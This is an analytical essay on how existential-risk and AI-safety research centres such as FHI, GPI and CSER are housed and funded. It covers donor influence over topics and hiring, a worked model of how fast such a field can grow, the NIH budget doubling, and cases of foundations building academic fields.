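A group that spins out of a university needs its own legal form, trustees or directors, bank account, payroll, insurance and office. Staff have to change employers, and those from abroad may need new visas. Donors have to decide whether to send future grants to the new organisation. Until the group has a legal existence of its own, a charity acting as its fiscal sponsor can receive and spend money on its behalf.

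The departure was good for the governance team but made things harder for the colleagues who stayed. FHI lost its largest group about a year into the hiring freeze, when it could not easily replace anyone. The people most able to attract their own funding are also the most able to leave, so a struggling centre may lose its strongest team first.

Other groups stay in their universities and ask a charity to handle tasks that the university does slowly. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, founded in 2017, buys goods and services for university researchers who work on existential risk. If a laboratory wants a programmer for three months, a charity like this can hire one directly and let the laboratory use the work. The professor does not have to ask the university to advertise a job or approve a contractor, and the money never passes through the university's accounts.

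This would suit a project like Kulveit's, which mainly needed outside software engineers. It is less useful for a group that needs a new postdoc, because a charity can't appoint someone to a university post or let them supervise a doctorate. The charity also can't hire staff for a centre on the university's behalf if the university objects to the centre itself.

GPI used a third arrangement. Open Philanthropy sent the £2,065,000 through the Effective Ventures Foundation and divided the later £2,395,000 between Effective Ventures and Oxford. Open Philanthropy describes what each part paid for only as "operational costs". The usual advantage of such a split is that the charity can quickly pay for events, travel or its own staff, while the university pays its employees.

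Splitting the money in this way exposes a centre to trouble at either of two organisations. Open Philanthropy's £2,065,000 grant appears to date from February 2023, three months after FTX collapsed. Effective Ventures was then facing claims over money it had received from FTX. A charity normally keeps restricted grants separate from its other funds, but a large claim can still worry donors and take up its managers' time.

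People who work side by side may have different employers and rules. University regulations barred FHI's staff from using the nap room in Trajan House, although people from the charities in the building could use it.

### University or independent organisation?

Universities usually hire more slowly than independent organisations. GPI recruited its three philosophers in autumn 2020, and they arrived about nine to fifteen months later. Some of that wait was probably deliberate, because academics often move at the start of a teaching year. A small independent organisation can hire someone in a few weeks if the candidate is free, which matters when a donor wants work on a new AI system or an outbreak. But quick hiring can mean fewer checks. Outside academics sat on FHI's appointment panels, which frustrated the institute but gave candidates some protection against a director favouring his friends.

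Pay is also more flexible outside a university. The senior economist at GPI would have earned between £41,526 and £49,553. Ough notes that FHI, despite its generous donors, also had to keep to Oxford's pay scale, so it couldn't match a technology company's offer even with £13.3 million. An independent organisation could have offered a programmer twice as much if its donors agreed, but it would then have had money for fewer people.

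Universities have a clear advantage in teaching. FHI's scholarships supported doctoral students from nearly every part of Oxford, who could work on its topics while earning a degree in their own subject. GPI's pre-doctoral programme for economics graduates lists 14 later placements, including two each at Chicago and the London School of Economics. An independent organisation can take interns and fellows, as FHI also did, but it needs a university partner to offer them a doctorate.

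The value of a university's name is harder to judge. FHI's staff were reluctant to leave Oxford because they wanted to keep its name. At least eight of them spoke to the British parliament, and Boris Johnson quoted Toby Ord's book at the United Nations. It's impossible to say how much of this attention they would have received at an unknown charity. The Centre for the Governance of AI did well after leaving Oxford, according to Sandberg, but it had already spent four years building a reputation there. A university may also care more than a small charity about embarrassment, as FHI found when its director's old email became public.

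Neither kind of home has been especially secure.

| Organisation | Home | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford | 2005 to 2024 | the university closed it |
| Forethought Foundation | Centre for Effective Altruism | 2018 to 2024 | shut down |
| Global Priorities Institute | Oxford | 2018 to 2025 | closed, with no public reason |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Oxford until 2021, then independent | since 2017 | open |

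Four organisations are too few to compare survival rates, and all four moved in the same circles and shared some donors. FHI lasted longest, mostly on three-year and five-year funding, and for its first fifteen years Oxford let it hire and raise funds. An independent FHI would have escaped the faculty's freeze, but a university is unlikely to run out of money for payroll. On its own, FHI might have done so in 2014, when it had seven weeks' reserves and most of its grants were about to end.

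An independent organisation has no parent institution that can stop it from hiring, but its donors can stop funding it and its trustees can close it. A university centre must satisfy both its donors and its department, and work that pleases one may irritate the other. CSER has done more than FHI did to fit in with its university, by teaching a degree and joining a larger institute, which should make it harder for Cambridge to drop.

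The research may continue after the centre closes. Oxford predicted that others at the university would carry on FHI's work, and some have. Ord now works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, whose founder gave FHI its first funding.

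## Do donors shape what is studied?

Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million grant let FHI's staff study what they thought mattered most. Critics of the field object that such grants let a few rich people decide what matters.

### The case against the donors

One of the fullest versions of this criticism came from two researchers whose institutes depended on donors, Carla Zoe Cremer at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates research on existential risk. This approach combines transhumanism (the hope that technology will turn people into something better than human), total utilitarianism (the aim of creating as much well-being as possible, partly by adding more happy people) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now). Under this approach, a fair and peaceful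 society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe.

Few people hold all three beliefs, but Cremer and Kemp think these beliefs appeal to the field's main funders. They list Elon Musk's $10 million for the Future of Life Institute, a $25 million programme backed by Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and $55 million from Open Philanthropy to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Musk also sat on CSER's advisory board, and Jaan Tallinn, another donor, co-founded CSER.

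Several donors own, or have owned, shares in AI companies. Tallinn led the first large funding round of the AI company Anthropic, announced in 2021, and the other investors included Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants. A researcher who wants AI companies to stop may therefore need a salary from someone who would lose money if they did. Cremer and Kemp note that risk researchers readily propose bans on dangerous biological experiments but usually recommend making AI safer, not stopping it. In a later version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) add that this approach suits elites who themselves contribute to existential risk.

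The contrast between biology and AI has weakened. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, whose signatories included Musk and Tallinn, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Tallinn had also given CSER its seed money years before Anthropic existed, though he had reportedly already invested in another AI company, DeepMind.

The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader accusation. In a paper presented on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they blame a set of related beliefs for the race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most things people can. The set includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they say that Tallinn, Moskovitz, Musk, the investor Marc Andreessen and other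 billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into it.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether a label for such loosely connected beliefs tells us anything. The billionaires listed give some reason for doubt, because Andreessen has campaigned against slowing down AI while Tallinn has called for slowing it down. If the same ideology can lead to either position, it doesn't explain much about why a particular centre studies a particular risk.

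### Choosing the topics

A donor can change what a field studies without influencing anyone's conclusions, by paying for some topics and not others. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how American tobacco companies did this through their Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the council had spent more than $130 million, which supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the research was good, but most of the money went to subjects other than the effects of smoking on health, such as the basic biology of cancer.

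Donors to AI risk research also choose topics, usually openly. Schmidt Sciences publishes a list of questions it wants answered, and researchers with other questions have to find another funder. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts Coefficient Giving's share of the field's funding since 2017 at 30 to 40 per cent, while a rough estimate for 2025 is 60 to 90 per cent. Even a 30 per cent share would give one funder a lot of influence over which topics grow.

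FHI's interest in AI did not come from donors. Bostrom published a paper on existential risk in 2002, three years before the institute opened. Sandberg writes that by about 2010 FHI was turning away from human enhancement because its staff thought AI and other catastrophic risks would matter more. It hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, well before Musk's grants or Open Philanthropy's. Donors then helped decide how large each subject became.

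*A genealogy of AI safety*, an online analysis of grants and publications, found that funding and research rarely coincided. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system as it produces an answer, received about 37 times as much scientific attention as would be expected from its roughly $1 million in grants, so researchers were evidently not just following the grants. However, AI companies do much of this research themselves, and their spending wouldn't appear as grants. In AI governance, the money came before the publications, as one would expect if donors were influencing what was studied.

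Donors sometimes pay for a wider range of work than their critics suggest. For example, the "fairness" track of Tallinn's fund supported the Responsible AI Lab at Cornell with $170,000, about 0.5 per cent of the 2025 round.

### Choosing the people

Donors can influence who enters a field by funding the activities that draw people into it. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the AI safety community has spread its ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. A student could receive career advice, a prize and a fellowship all funded by the same donor before applying for a university job.

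*How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post article by Nitasha Tiku reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, describes a student group called Stanford AI Alignment. Its founder, Gabriel Mukobi, planned to recruit widely and then concentrate on the most promising students. The group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to protect their reputations in a field some people found dubious.

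This plan came from a student, not a donor, and most student societies recruit people who already like their subject. But students who rarely meet sceptical professors may choose a career before hearing the best objections to it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a similar point about the whole field, which built many of its own institutions outside universities and may have lost some of the benefits of academic life.

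University hiring rules can limit a donor's influence over appointments. Sandberg says some people FHI hired had to produce work that the outside academics on its appointment panels could understand. Open Philanthropy could fund a post but couldn't simply choose who got it.

A donor who funds a professor directly has more choice. Abdalla and Abdalla cite press reports that Schmidt took private advice on which AI ethicists his foundation should support. He also asked Joichi Ito, formerly of the MIT Media Lab, about funding a particular professor. Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call for proposals has outside reviewers help decide what to fund, which should make personal connections less important.

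### What researchers don't publish

When *Democratising Risk* appeared, Cremer wrote that the paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors. By her account, many effective altruists disagreed politely and helped to improve the paper. Others tried to stop its publication, including senior scholars who said privately that criticising the movement's central figures could cost people funding from donors such as Open Philanthropy. Several readers thanked the pair but said they wouldn't have dared to write such a paper themselves.

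Cremer's account is good evidence that some researchers feared losing money. It doesn't show that a donor punished anyone, and she said that she and Kemp didn't know whether the fears were justified. The paper came out with FHI's and CSER's names on the first page. William MacAskill replied publicly that he was sorry about what happened and would be excited to fund serious criticism of effective altruism and longtermism.

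Researchers can keep quiet because they wrongly expect a donor to object to criticism. Open Philanthropy might have been happy to support its critics, but that would have made no difference to a researcher who never asked. Researchers on two-year contracts in a field with few employers have good reason to be cautious.

Defenders of effective altruism have asked for more examples of critics who suffered for what they wrote. Critics answer that frightened people don't publish, so there are few examples to find. An anonymous survey comparing donor-funded researchers with colleagues in permanent posts could help to settle this, but nobody seems to have published one for the risk centres.

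Some researchers have similar worries about computer science as a whole. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what mainstream computer science publications can say. They made this argument when introducing a special issue of a journal, and it is a judgement about the field rather than a measurement.

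### Interference, and money from companies

No former member of FHI or CSER appears to have said publicly that a private donor changed a paper or demanded a particular conclusion. The clearest cases of interference involve companies. Abdalla and Abdalla report that Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a law conference at the University of Toronto after law students there helped bring charges against a chain of shops for selling tobacco to a minor. They also cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its public relations staff about research on certain topics. Those scientists were Google's employees, so the documents don't show that it gave similar orders to academics it funded.

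Abdalla and Abdalla looked at the websites and CVs of research professors in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley to count how many had ever received a grant or award from one of 14 technology companies.

| Professors | Funding known | Ever funded by a listed company | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 149 | 77 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 83 | 48 | 58% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 33 | 19 | 58% |

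Professors who had written about ethics were as likely to have received company funding as AI professors in general, so companies don't seem to have singled out ethicists for support. But a university that wanted an AI professor with no history of company funding would have had far fewer candidates to choose from.

The count includes small awards from years earlier and leaves out 118 professors whose funding was unclear. These four rich universities may attract more company money than most. The main weakness is that Abdalla and Abdalla didn't test whether the money had changed anyone's research. They say they can't prove that technology companies intend to influence academics, and that the tobacco companies' motives became known only when lawsuits exposed their internal documents.

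Company funding creates a sharper conflict of interest than most private donations, because the researchers may be studying the company's own product. A team testing whether an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon may also need special access to the model, which the developer can refuse. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that this forces even critics to deal with the companies. One company may supply both money and access to models, as OpenAI does through its safety fellowship.

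### What FHI's staff said about their funders

FHI's staff complained more about public and company funders than about philanthropists. Early grants had led them into less relevant work, and the Amlin project was a poor fit. Beckstead recorded in 2014 that Bostrom and Daniel Dewey, whose salary came from a private donor, could work almost entirely on what they thought most important, while other researchers were under "fairly substantial constraints from institutional funders". The institutional funders had also asked FHI not to keep its progress reports online.

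The staff were hardly neutral. Beckstead, who was one of them, wrote his notes to explain what FHI could do with more money, so potential donors were an obvious audience. His notes also don't show a clear split between private money that left researchers free and public money that restricted them. Bostrom had as much freedom as Dewey, although his pay came from one of FHI's two large institutional projects. That project was probably the one from the Martin School, which began with a private gift. FHI's experience is therefore better evidence about the effect of a grant's conditions than about the effect of who gave it.

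Sandberg says that Open Philanthropy's money left FHI free to expand as it wished, and describes the foundation as "aligned with FHI's mission". Researchers who already agree with a donor have little reason to feel constrained, and a director with very different ideas might never have received the grant. Sandberg's account is therefore good evidence against interference, but it does little to answer the charge that donors choose which people and ideas to support.

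### A comparison from biology

The best evidence on loosely restricted funding comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which studied scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. In the 1990s, this American charity appointed biologists for five years at a time while they stayed at their universities. It let them change direction, tended to be lenient at the first review, and reduced their funding gradually if it didn't renew their appointments. Grants from the National Institutes of Health, by contrast, pay for a specific project, and a scientist whose project fails may struggle to get another grant.

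The economists compared 73 biologists whom the charity had appointed in the mid-1990s with about 400 who had won prizes for promising young scientists and relied mainly on the NIH. Because the charity chooses people who are already doing well, the economists gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier careers resembled those of the charity's scientists. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, as the study of late NIH grants did.

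The comparison suggested that the charity's scientists published about 39 per cent more papers than they otherwise would have, and nearly twice as many in the most-cited 1 per cent. They also had about a third more flops, meaning papers cited less than their least-cited work from before their appointment. Their topics changed more too. Greater talent alone could explain the successes, but having more failures as well suggests that they were taking bigger risks.

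The charity may still have seen signs, missing from the scientists' records, that they were about to do exceptional work. It also gave them more money and prestige, so the study can't isolate the effect of freedom. All the scientists had strong records and university posts, unlike many of the young researchers on short contracts at FHI. Citations don't show whether research reduced a risk, or whether its author felt able to criticise a funder.

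If the result applies to risk research, longer and more flexible grants would help researchers follow ideas their donors hadn't expected, but would do less for people the donors never chose. The charity's scientists also didn't have to worry about offending a living founder, since Howard Hughes died in 1976.

### Safeguards

Universities usually review large gifts before accepting them, asking where the money came from, whether the donor could embarrass the university, and whether the conditions would restrict academic freedom. Reviewers should therefore turn away a donor who wants to approve papers before publication. But they have little reason to refuse a donor who funds only AI research, because universities often accept gifts for particular subjects. Reviewers can also miss serious problems. Stanford accepted money from FTX before the exchange collapsed, though many professional investors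 had also trusted the company.

An endowed chair protects its holder from donor pressure better than a short grant does. Once a donor such as Carl Feinberg has handed over the capital, he can't easily take it back if he dislikes what the professor writes. However, the chair's title still determines the subject, and the chair doesn't protect a postdoc who needs a new grant next year.

Disclosing funding costs researchers less than refusing it. They name their funders in their papers so that readers can allow for possible bias. Abdalla and Abdalla think this only tells readers that a problem exists, and would rather cut or severely limit financial ties between academics and industry. A risk centre could probably do without company money, but the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) would never have opened if it had also refused private donors.

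A company can also give through an organisation that chooses the projects, as OpenAI did with its $7.5 million for the Alignment Project. This gave OpenAI less opportunity to pick researchers it liked, although the researchers who were funded could still find out where the money came from. The gift is too recent to show any effect on what they publish.

Having several funders, as CSER does, helps if they would react differently to criticism, but donors who take advice from the same people may make similar choices. Public money may add more variety. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that public funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the larger estimates of Coefficient Giving's share. But governments also have their own preferences, as NIAID's sudden retreat from pandemic preparedness shows.

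Independent reviewers can stop a donor from just funding friends, but they may also prefer familiar subjects. Tallinn's fund is biased toward unfamiliar subjects, because one enthusiastic recommender can be enough for a project to get a grant.

Cremer has also proposed protection for whistleblowers, more openness about funding decisions and money for critical work. *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows* calls it surprising how little effective altruists discussed adopting her reforms after FTX collapsed.

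Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these safeguards makes researchers at a risk centre more independent. Since MacAskill has offered to fund critics, one simple check would be to count the serious critics of the field's donors who have received grants and see whether they later found jobs in the field.

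## How quickly can a field grow on this kind of money?

Coefficient Giving expected to commit about six times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2024. The number of researchers can't grow that fast, because someone has to find and appoint new researchers, then supervise them until they know the subject. A delay at any step slows the whole field.

### A simple model of hiring

A field's size next year depends on how many researchers stay and how many join:

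next year's researchers = this year's researchers × (1 − departure rate) + hires

The number of new hires is set by the lowest of three limits: how many new posts donors can fund after paying existing staff, how many qualified people apply, and how many newcomers universities and nonprofits can appoint and supervise.

This example uses invented numbers. A field has 100 researchers, who cost £100,000 each, and a budget of £10 million a year. One researcher in ten leaves each year. Thirty qualified people apply each year, and hosts can take one newcomer for every four researchers they already have. At the end of year 1, donors double the budget to £20 million a year and keep it there.

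| Year | Researchers | New posts the money allows | Qualified applicants | Newcomers hosts can take | Hired for next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 115 | 96 | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| 3 | 132 | 81 | 30 | 33 | 30 |
| 4 | 149 | 66 | 30 | 37 | 30 |
| 5 | 164 | 52 | 30 | 41 | 30 |
| 6 | 178 | 40 | 30 | 44 | 30 |
| 7 | 190 | 29 | 30 | 47 | 29 |
| 8 | 200 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
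| 9 | 200 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 10 | 200 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20 |

The budget doubles at once, but the field takes seven years to double in size. The hosts limit hiring for the first two years, the supply of applicants limits it for the next four, and money limits it from year 7. Until the field has doubled, donors offer a total of £27.2 million more than it can spend on researchers, which is well over a year's budget.

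From year 8, renewals take up 180 of the 200 posts. Only 20 people a year can join, compared with 30 a few years earlier, so a candidate who would have got a job in year 6 may not get one in year 8. The timing is particularly bad for doctoral students. Someone who starts a five-year doctorate at the beginning of year 3, when jobs are plentiful, finishes at the end of year 7, just as hiring falls. If the boom has raised the number of qualified applicants to 60, two-thirds of them will not find a post.

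The departure rate matters as much as the budget. At FHI, roughly seven in ten people got no extension when their three-year contracts ended. If the same share left a field at the end of every such contract, the average stay would be about 4.3 years. With 30 hires a year, the field would level off at about 129 researchers, however much money donors offered. The rate for a whole field should be lower than FHI's, because people who leave one centre often join another. Even so, a donor might enlarge a field more by paying for longer contracts than for more contracts.

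Slower growth in funding would leave this field almost as large. If donors raised the budget by 10 per cent a year, it would have 188 researchers in year 8, 12 fewer than with faster growth, and donors would have offered about £104 million over those seven years instead of £140 million. But hiring would still fall once the budget stopped growing, because new posts would again depend on people leaving.

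### FHI met all three limits

In 2014, lack of money was limiting hiring at FHI. The institute had recently wanted to hire four applicants but could afford only one, and it had hired another a year later. According to Beckstead, an FHI researcher typically published about four papers a year as sole or main author, so a one-year delay in hiring someone could mean about four fewer papers.

Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead he thought a shortage of talent would matter more if FHI received about £2 million at short notice, nearly three times its annual budget. He expected that a more systematic search for talent would easily solve the problem, and said FHI would do one if it saw a large increase in funding coming.

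The large increase in funding came in 2018, but FHI couldn't find enough suitable researchers by advertising. Sandberg recalls that its job advertisements drew many applicants, but that they often seemed too focused on narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's. FHI started its Research Scholars Programme and its doctoral scholarships that year partly to train the kind of candidate it couldn't find. But training takes time, and some of the first doctoral students would still have been writing their theses when the faculty froze hiring in 2020, with much of the new money unspent.

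This history covers one unusual institute and comes from its own staff. FHI's preference for generalists may have made suitable people harder to find than for a laboratory with a narrower subject. But its main limit changed from money to talent and then to its host university within about six years, so a donor in 2020 who relied on the 2014 diagnosis would have sent money that FHI couldn't use.

AI safety now has many more beginners. Short research fellowships are expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and several accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Employers reportedly struggle to hire experienced managers and senior researchers who can work independently and supervise others. A centre with one senior researcher can't take ten new graduates at once, even if all ten are good and a donor will pay them.

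Universities can't produce senior researchers quickly either. A doctorate may take five years, and most people then spend several more as postdocs before they can lead a group. CSER partly avoided this delay because its founders already held senior posts. In 2014 it expected Huw Price could direct the first three years of research while it looked for a full-time director.

AI changes much faster than this. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) says that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double nine times during a three-year grant and fifteen times during a five-year doctorate.

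### How many researchers are there?

The best-known count of people working on AI risk began with a blog post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, which estimated that about 400 people worked on the subject in 2022. According to *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, the same author's estimate had risen to 1,100 by 2025, with 600 people on technical AI safety and 500 on other work such as governance. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on AI safety count as one.

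The author listed organisations and used their staff pages and publications to estimate how many people at each worked on AI safety. The 2025 lists cover about 70 technical organisations and 45 others. They include companies, government institutes, advocacy groups and at least one student group, so the total is larger than the number of researchers in the ordinary sense. But the lists leave out academics who study AI safety without belonging to an organisation known for it.

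On the 2025 lists, groups that are clearly part of universities employ about 130 of the 620 technical staff (21 per cent) and about 53 of the 489 other staff (11 per cent), or roughly one in six of the people counted. The true share is probably higher because the lists omit some academics. The author suspects that the number of people working on AI safety has grown faster in universities than at new effective altruist organisations.

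Estimates for single centres can be far off. In discussing the 2022 count, the author conservatively suggested five people for the Leverhulme Centre, because many of its fellows worked elsewhere. The 2025 list counts 25 there, although a researcher at the centre thought only about a quarter of them worked on the most relevant topics. The same list counts ten technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, while someone at that centre estimated about 18. It counts three people at CSER, because most of the staff there study other risks or teach.

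Growth is harder to measure than size. An increase from 400 to 1,100 in three years is about 40 per cent a year, but part of it comes from listing organisations that the earlier count missed. A curve fitted to the technical organisations gives 21 per cent a year. This is probably too low, because the calculation overstates the early numbers by assuming that each organisation always had as many staff as it has now. One person who worked in the field in 2015 remembers at most 30 people doing such research. Growth from 30 to 600 in ten years would be about 35 per cent a year.

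If it grew by 20 to 40 per cent a year, the field would double every two to four years. To grow by 30 per cent in a year while losing 10 per cent of its people, a field has to hire 40 newcomers for every 100 existing staff. That is more than the hosts in the example could take, and a university department would find it very hard to sustain.

Nobody seems to have published a similar count for biosecurity. Its size would depend on who was included, such as virologists who study natural outbreaks. Including everyone with a federal biodefence grant would make it very large, but probably only about ten people worked full-time on mirror bacteria in 2025. Coefficient Giving has given about $24 million a year to biosecurity since 2015, enough to pay for 120 people at $200,000 each. Some of this went to laboratories, where a grant supports fewer people, but other funders support researchers too. The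 specialised field is therefore probably in the low hundreds at most, though this is a guess based on one donor's spending.

### What happened when the NIH budget doubled

Biomedical research in the United States went through something like the ten-year example on a much larger scale. Congress raised the NIH's budget from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003. Scientists hadn't expected such a large or rapid increase, according to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, and the agency had to spend each year's money within that year. The budget had been growing by about 9 per cent a year since 1970. During the doubling it grew by almost 15 per cent a year, according to *The writing on the wall*.

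American universities couldn't train scientists fast enough to fill the new research jobs. Many of the additional postdocs had earned their doctorates abroad, and the number of permanent faculty posts didn't rise to match, according to *Are Graduate Students Rational?*. Even among winners of a prestigious national fellowship in 1992 to 1994, only 27 per cent had a tenured or tenure-track post eight years later.

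The number of medical school faculty members with PhDs rose by 48 per cent between 1993 and 2004 and then fell slightly, according to *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows*. But universities were also making faculty salaries more dependent on NIH grants, so the new jobs weren't always secure. According to *The writing on the wall*, competition between universities made this worse, because each hired more investigators and built more laboratories to win grants, and then needed still more grants to pay for them.

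Between 2003 and 2015 the NIH budget lost 22 per cent of its purchasing power. Over the same period, the number of people applying for its research grants rose from about 60,000 in the five years to 2003 to almost 90,000 in the five years to 2015. The number who succeeded stayed at about 27,500, according to *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding*, so the share who got a grant fell from 46 to 31 per cent. A similar loss of purchasing power in the ten-year example would leave enough money for 156 researchers instead of 200.

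Established scientists had to spend more time on applications. The share of funded applications for standard NIH laboratory grants that succeeded at the first attempt fell from 60 per cent early in the century to 30 per cent by the end of the decade, according to an extract from Paula Stephan's book *How Economics Shapes Science* in The Finch and Pea's *The state of R01 funding and how we got here* (2012).

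Younger scientists suffered most. The average age at which scientists won their first grant rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2009). Scientists aged 35 or under received 22 per cent of grants in 1980 and 3 per cent in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) examined these problems in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* because several groups wanted a similar increase for physics and related subjects. They argued that when two applicants are equally good, the government should favour the younger one, who has more years left to use what they learn from the research.

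The doubling wasn't the only cause. The average age of new grantees had been rising for decades, and the 2008 recession and 2013 budget cuts made matters worse, as *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* points out. The increase also paid for much research while it lasted, and the growing biotechnology industry gave many former postdocs good jobs. AI companies could similarly employ technical researchers from risk centres, but they have less use for specialists in biosecurity policy or population ethics.

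A private donor can avoid one of the NIH's problems because it doesn't have to spend its whole budget by the end of the year. It can save some money to pay for renewals when growth slows. But it will have less to save if it has promised to spend quickly because it thinks the danger is close.

### Fields that foundations helped to start

Some fields have grown from a few donor-funded centres into ordinary university subjects. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser looked for lessons the foundation could apply to AI risk. He found that the obvious methods often work. These include paying for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and centres.

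His most detailed case is bioethics, which American philanthropists supported with about $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The Rockefeller Foundation gave the Hastings Center much of its initial funding. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute, which opened in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. FHI had three salaried researchers and a director at a similar age.

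Bioethics then gained a source of income that didn't depend on these donors. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 American medical schools that replied required students to take a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools did, and they needed people to teach it. Hospitals also began to set up ethics committees. Bioethics already had textbooks and experts when this demand arose, partly because doctors' own organisations had neglected medical ethics. CSER's master's degree could create some demand for teachers of catastrophic risk, but no profession yet requires its members to study the subject.

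Supporters of law and economics, which uses economic theory to analyse legal rules, found a quicker way to enlarge their field. Henry Manne, a law professor, raised money for several-week courses that taught economics to other law professors. These professors had permanent jobs to return to, so the field gained academics without having to pay their salaries or wait for them to finish a doctorate. Manne also ran a fellowship programme that helped economists earn law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows found academic posts.

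The Olin Foundation, which had learned of law and economics from Manne, paid for programmes in it at several leading law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other schools wanted them too. Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million to the field between 1985 and 1989. The sum was small partly because the law schools were already paying most of the people involved. A donor interested in AI risk could likewise fund computer scientists who already have university posts, as some current research calls do.

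Building the field of geriatrics cost much more. By 2012, the John A. Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million to train doctors, nurses and social workers and support research on the care of old people. Some projects disappointed, but the foundation also helped get questions about geriatrics into medical licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject even without a grant.

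Funding helped cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology, a proposal for tiny machines that build things atom by atom, less. Donors sustained both for decades, but neither became an established science. Their supporters sought publicity before doing much technical work and were dismissive of scientists in the closest fields, who responded by excluding them. Muehlhauser also allows that both ideas may have been too unlikely to work.

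AI safety could have gone the same way. Sandberg writes that AI researchers doubted there was any real science in it, and that FHI's staff responded by regularly attending and publishing at AI conferences. This probably made it easier for students to join the field, because a paper at a major AI conference counts towards an academic job whatever its subject.

Muehlhauser's cases aren't a fair sample. He chose them partly because they resembled AI risk and had good written histories, and a field that a foundation tried and failed to start may leave no history. He acknowledges that most of his accounts rest on fairly brief reading. Open Philanthropy was also about to spend heavily on field-building, so it had reason to welcome the finding that field-building often works. His inclusion of two failures counts in the study's favour.

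Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment looked more systematically at ten academic fields that each aimed to develop a technology, including quantum computing, fusion power and RNA vaccines. They called a field self-sustaining if it could attract money and people without relying on a small group of funders or people. Eight of the ten had become self-sustaining, after a median of 18 years and a range of 5 to 63. The other two, one of which was essentially molecular nanotechnology, were still not self-sustaining after 31 and 40 years.

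Funders willing to risk failure usually appeared in the 20 years before a field became self-sustaining, but so did early prototypes, networks of researchers and a sense that progress was possible. The study can't show which of these caused the others. Growth can also depend on a discovery, and donors can pay people to look for one but can't control when it arrives. Quantum computing, for instance, depended on a few theorists in 1993. Peter Shor then published an algorithm that made the technology look strategically important, so by 1996 the American government was organising workshops and asking for proposals.

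*New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) traces the origins of more than 350 fields to new methods and tools. The growth of molecular biology from the 1930s could be explained by either funding or new methods, because the Rockefeller Foundation paid biologists to use techniques from physics and chemistry.

Counting from FHI's opening in 2005, catastrophic risk research is older than most of the fields Snodin and Kinniment studied were when they became self-sustaining. It wouldn't clearly meet their definition of self-sustaining, because one donor probably supplied more than half of the money for AI risk research in 2025. However, the fields they studied aimed to build something that governments or companies might want to buy, so their 18-year figure may be a poor guide to a field that mostly tries to prevent things.

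### Which limit matters most now?

For AI risk as a whole, money has been growing faster than the number of people. Coefficient Giving's commitments in 2025 came to about $320,000 for each of the 1,100 people counted that year. If the number of people grew by 40 per cent in 2026 and the donor committed $1 billion, the amount per person would be about $650,000. Some of the money is for computing or for later years, and many of the people counted work for companies or governments. Still, if money were the main limit on the field, the amount per person would probably not double in a year.

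Donors are also short of staff. Probably only 30 to 60 people in the world assess AI safety grants full-time. An application goes unfunded if the donor has money but nobody free to read it.

University centres, by contrast, receive little of the new money. A centre that has a strong candidate and a willing department but no funds could grow almost immediately if a donor offered to pay for the post. But the next few hires would need supervisors, offices and approval from a faculty, which take longer to arrange even with money.

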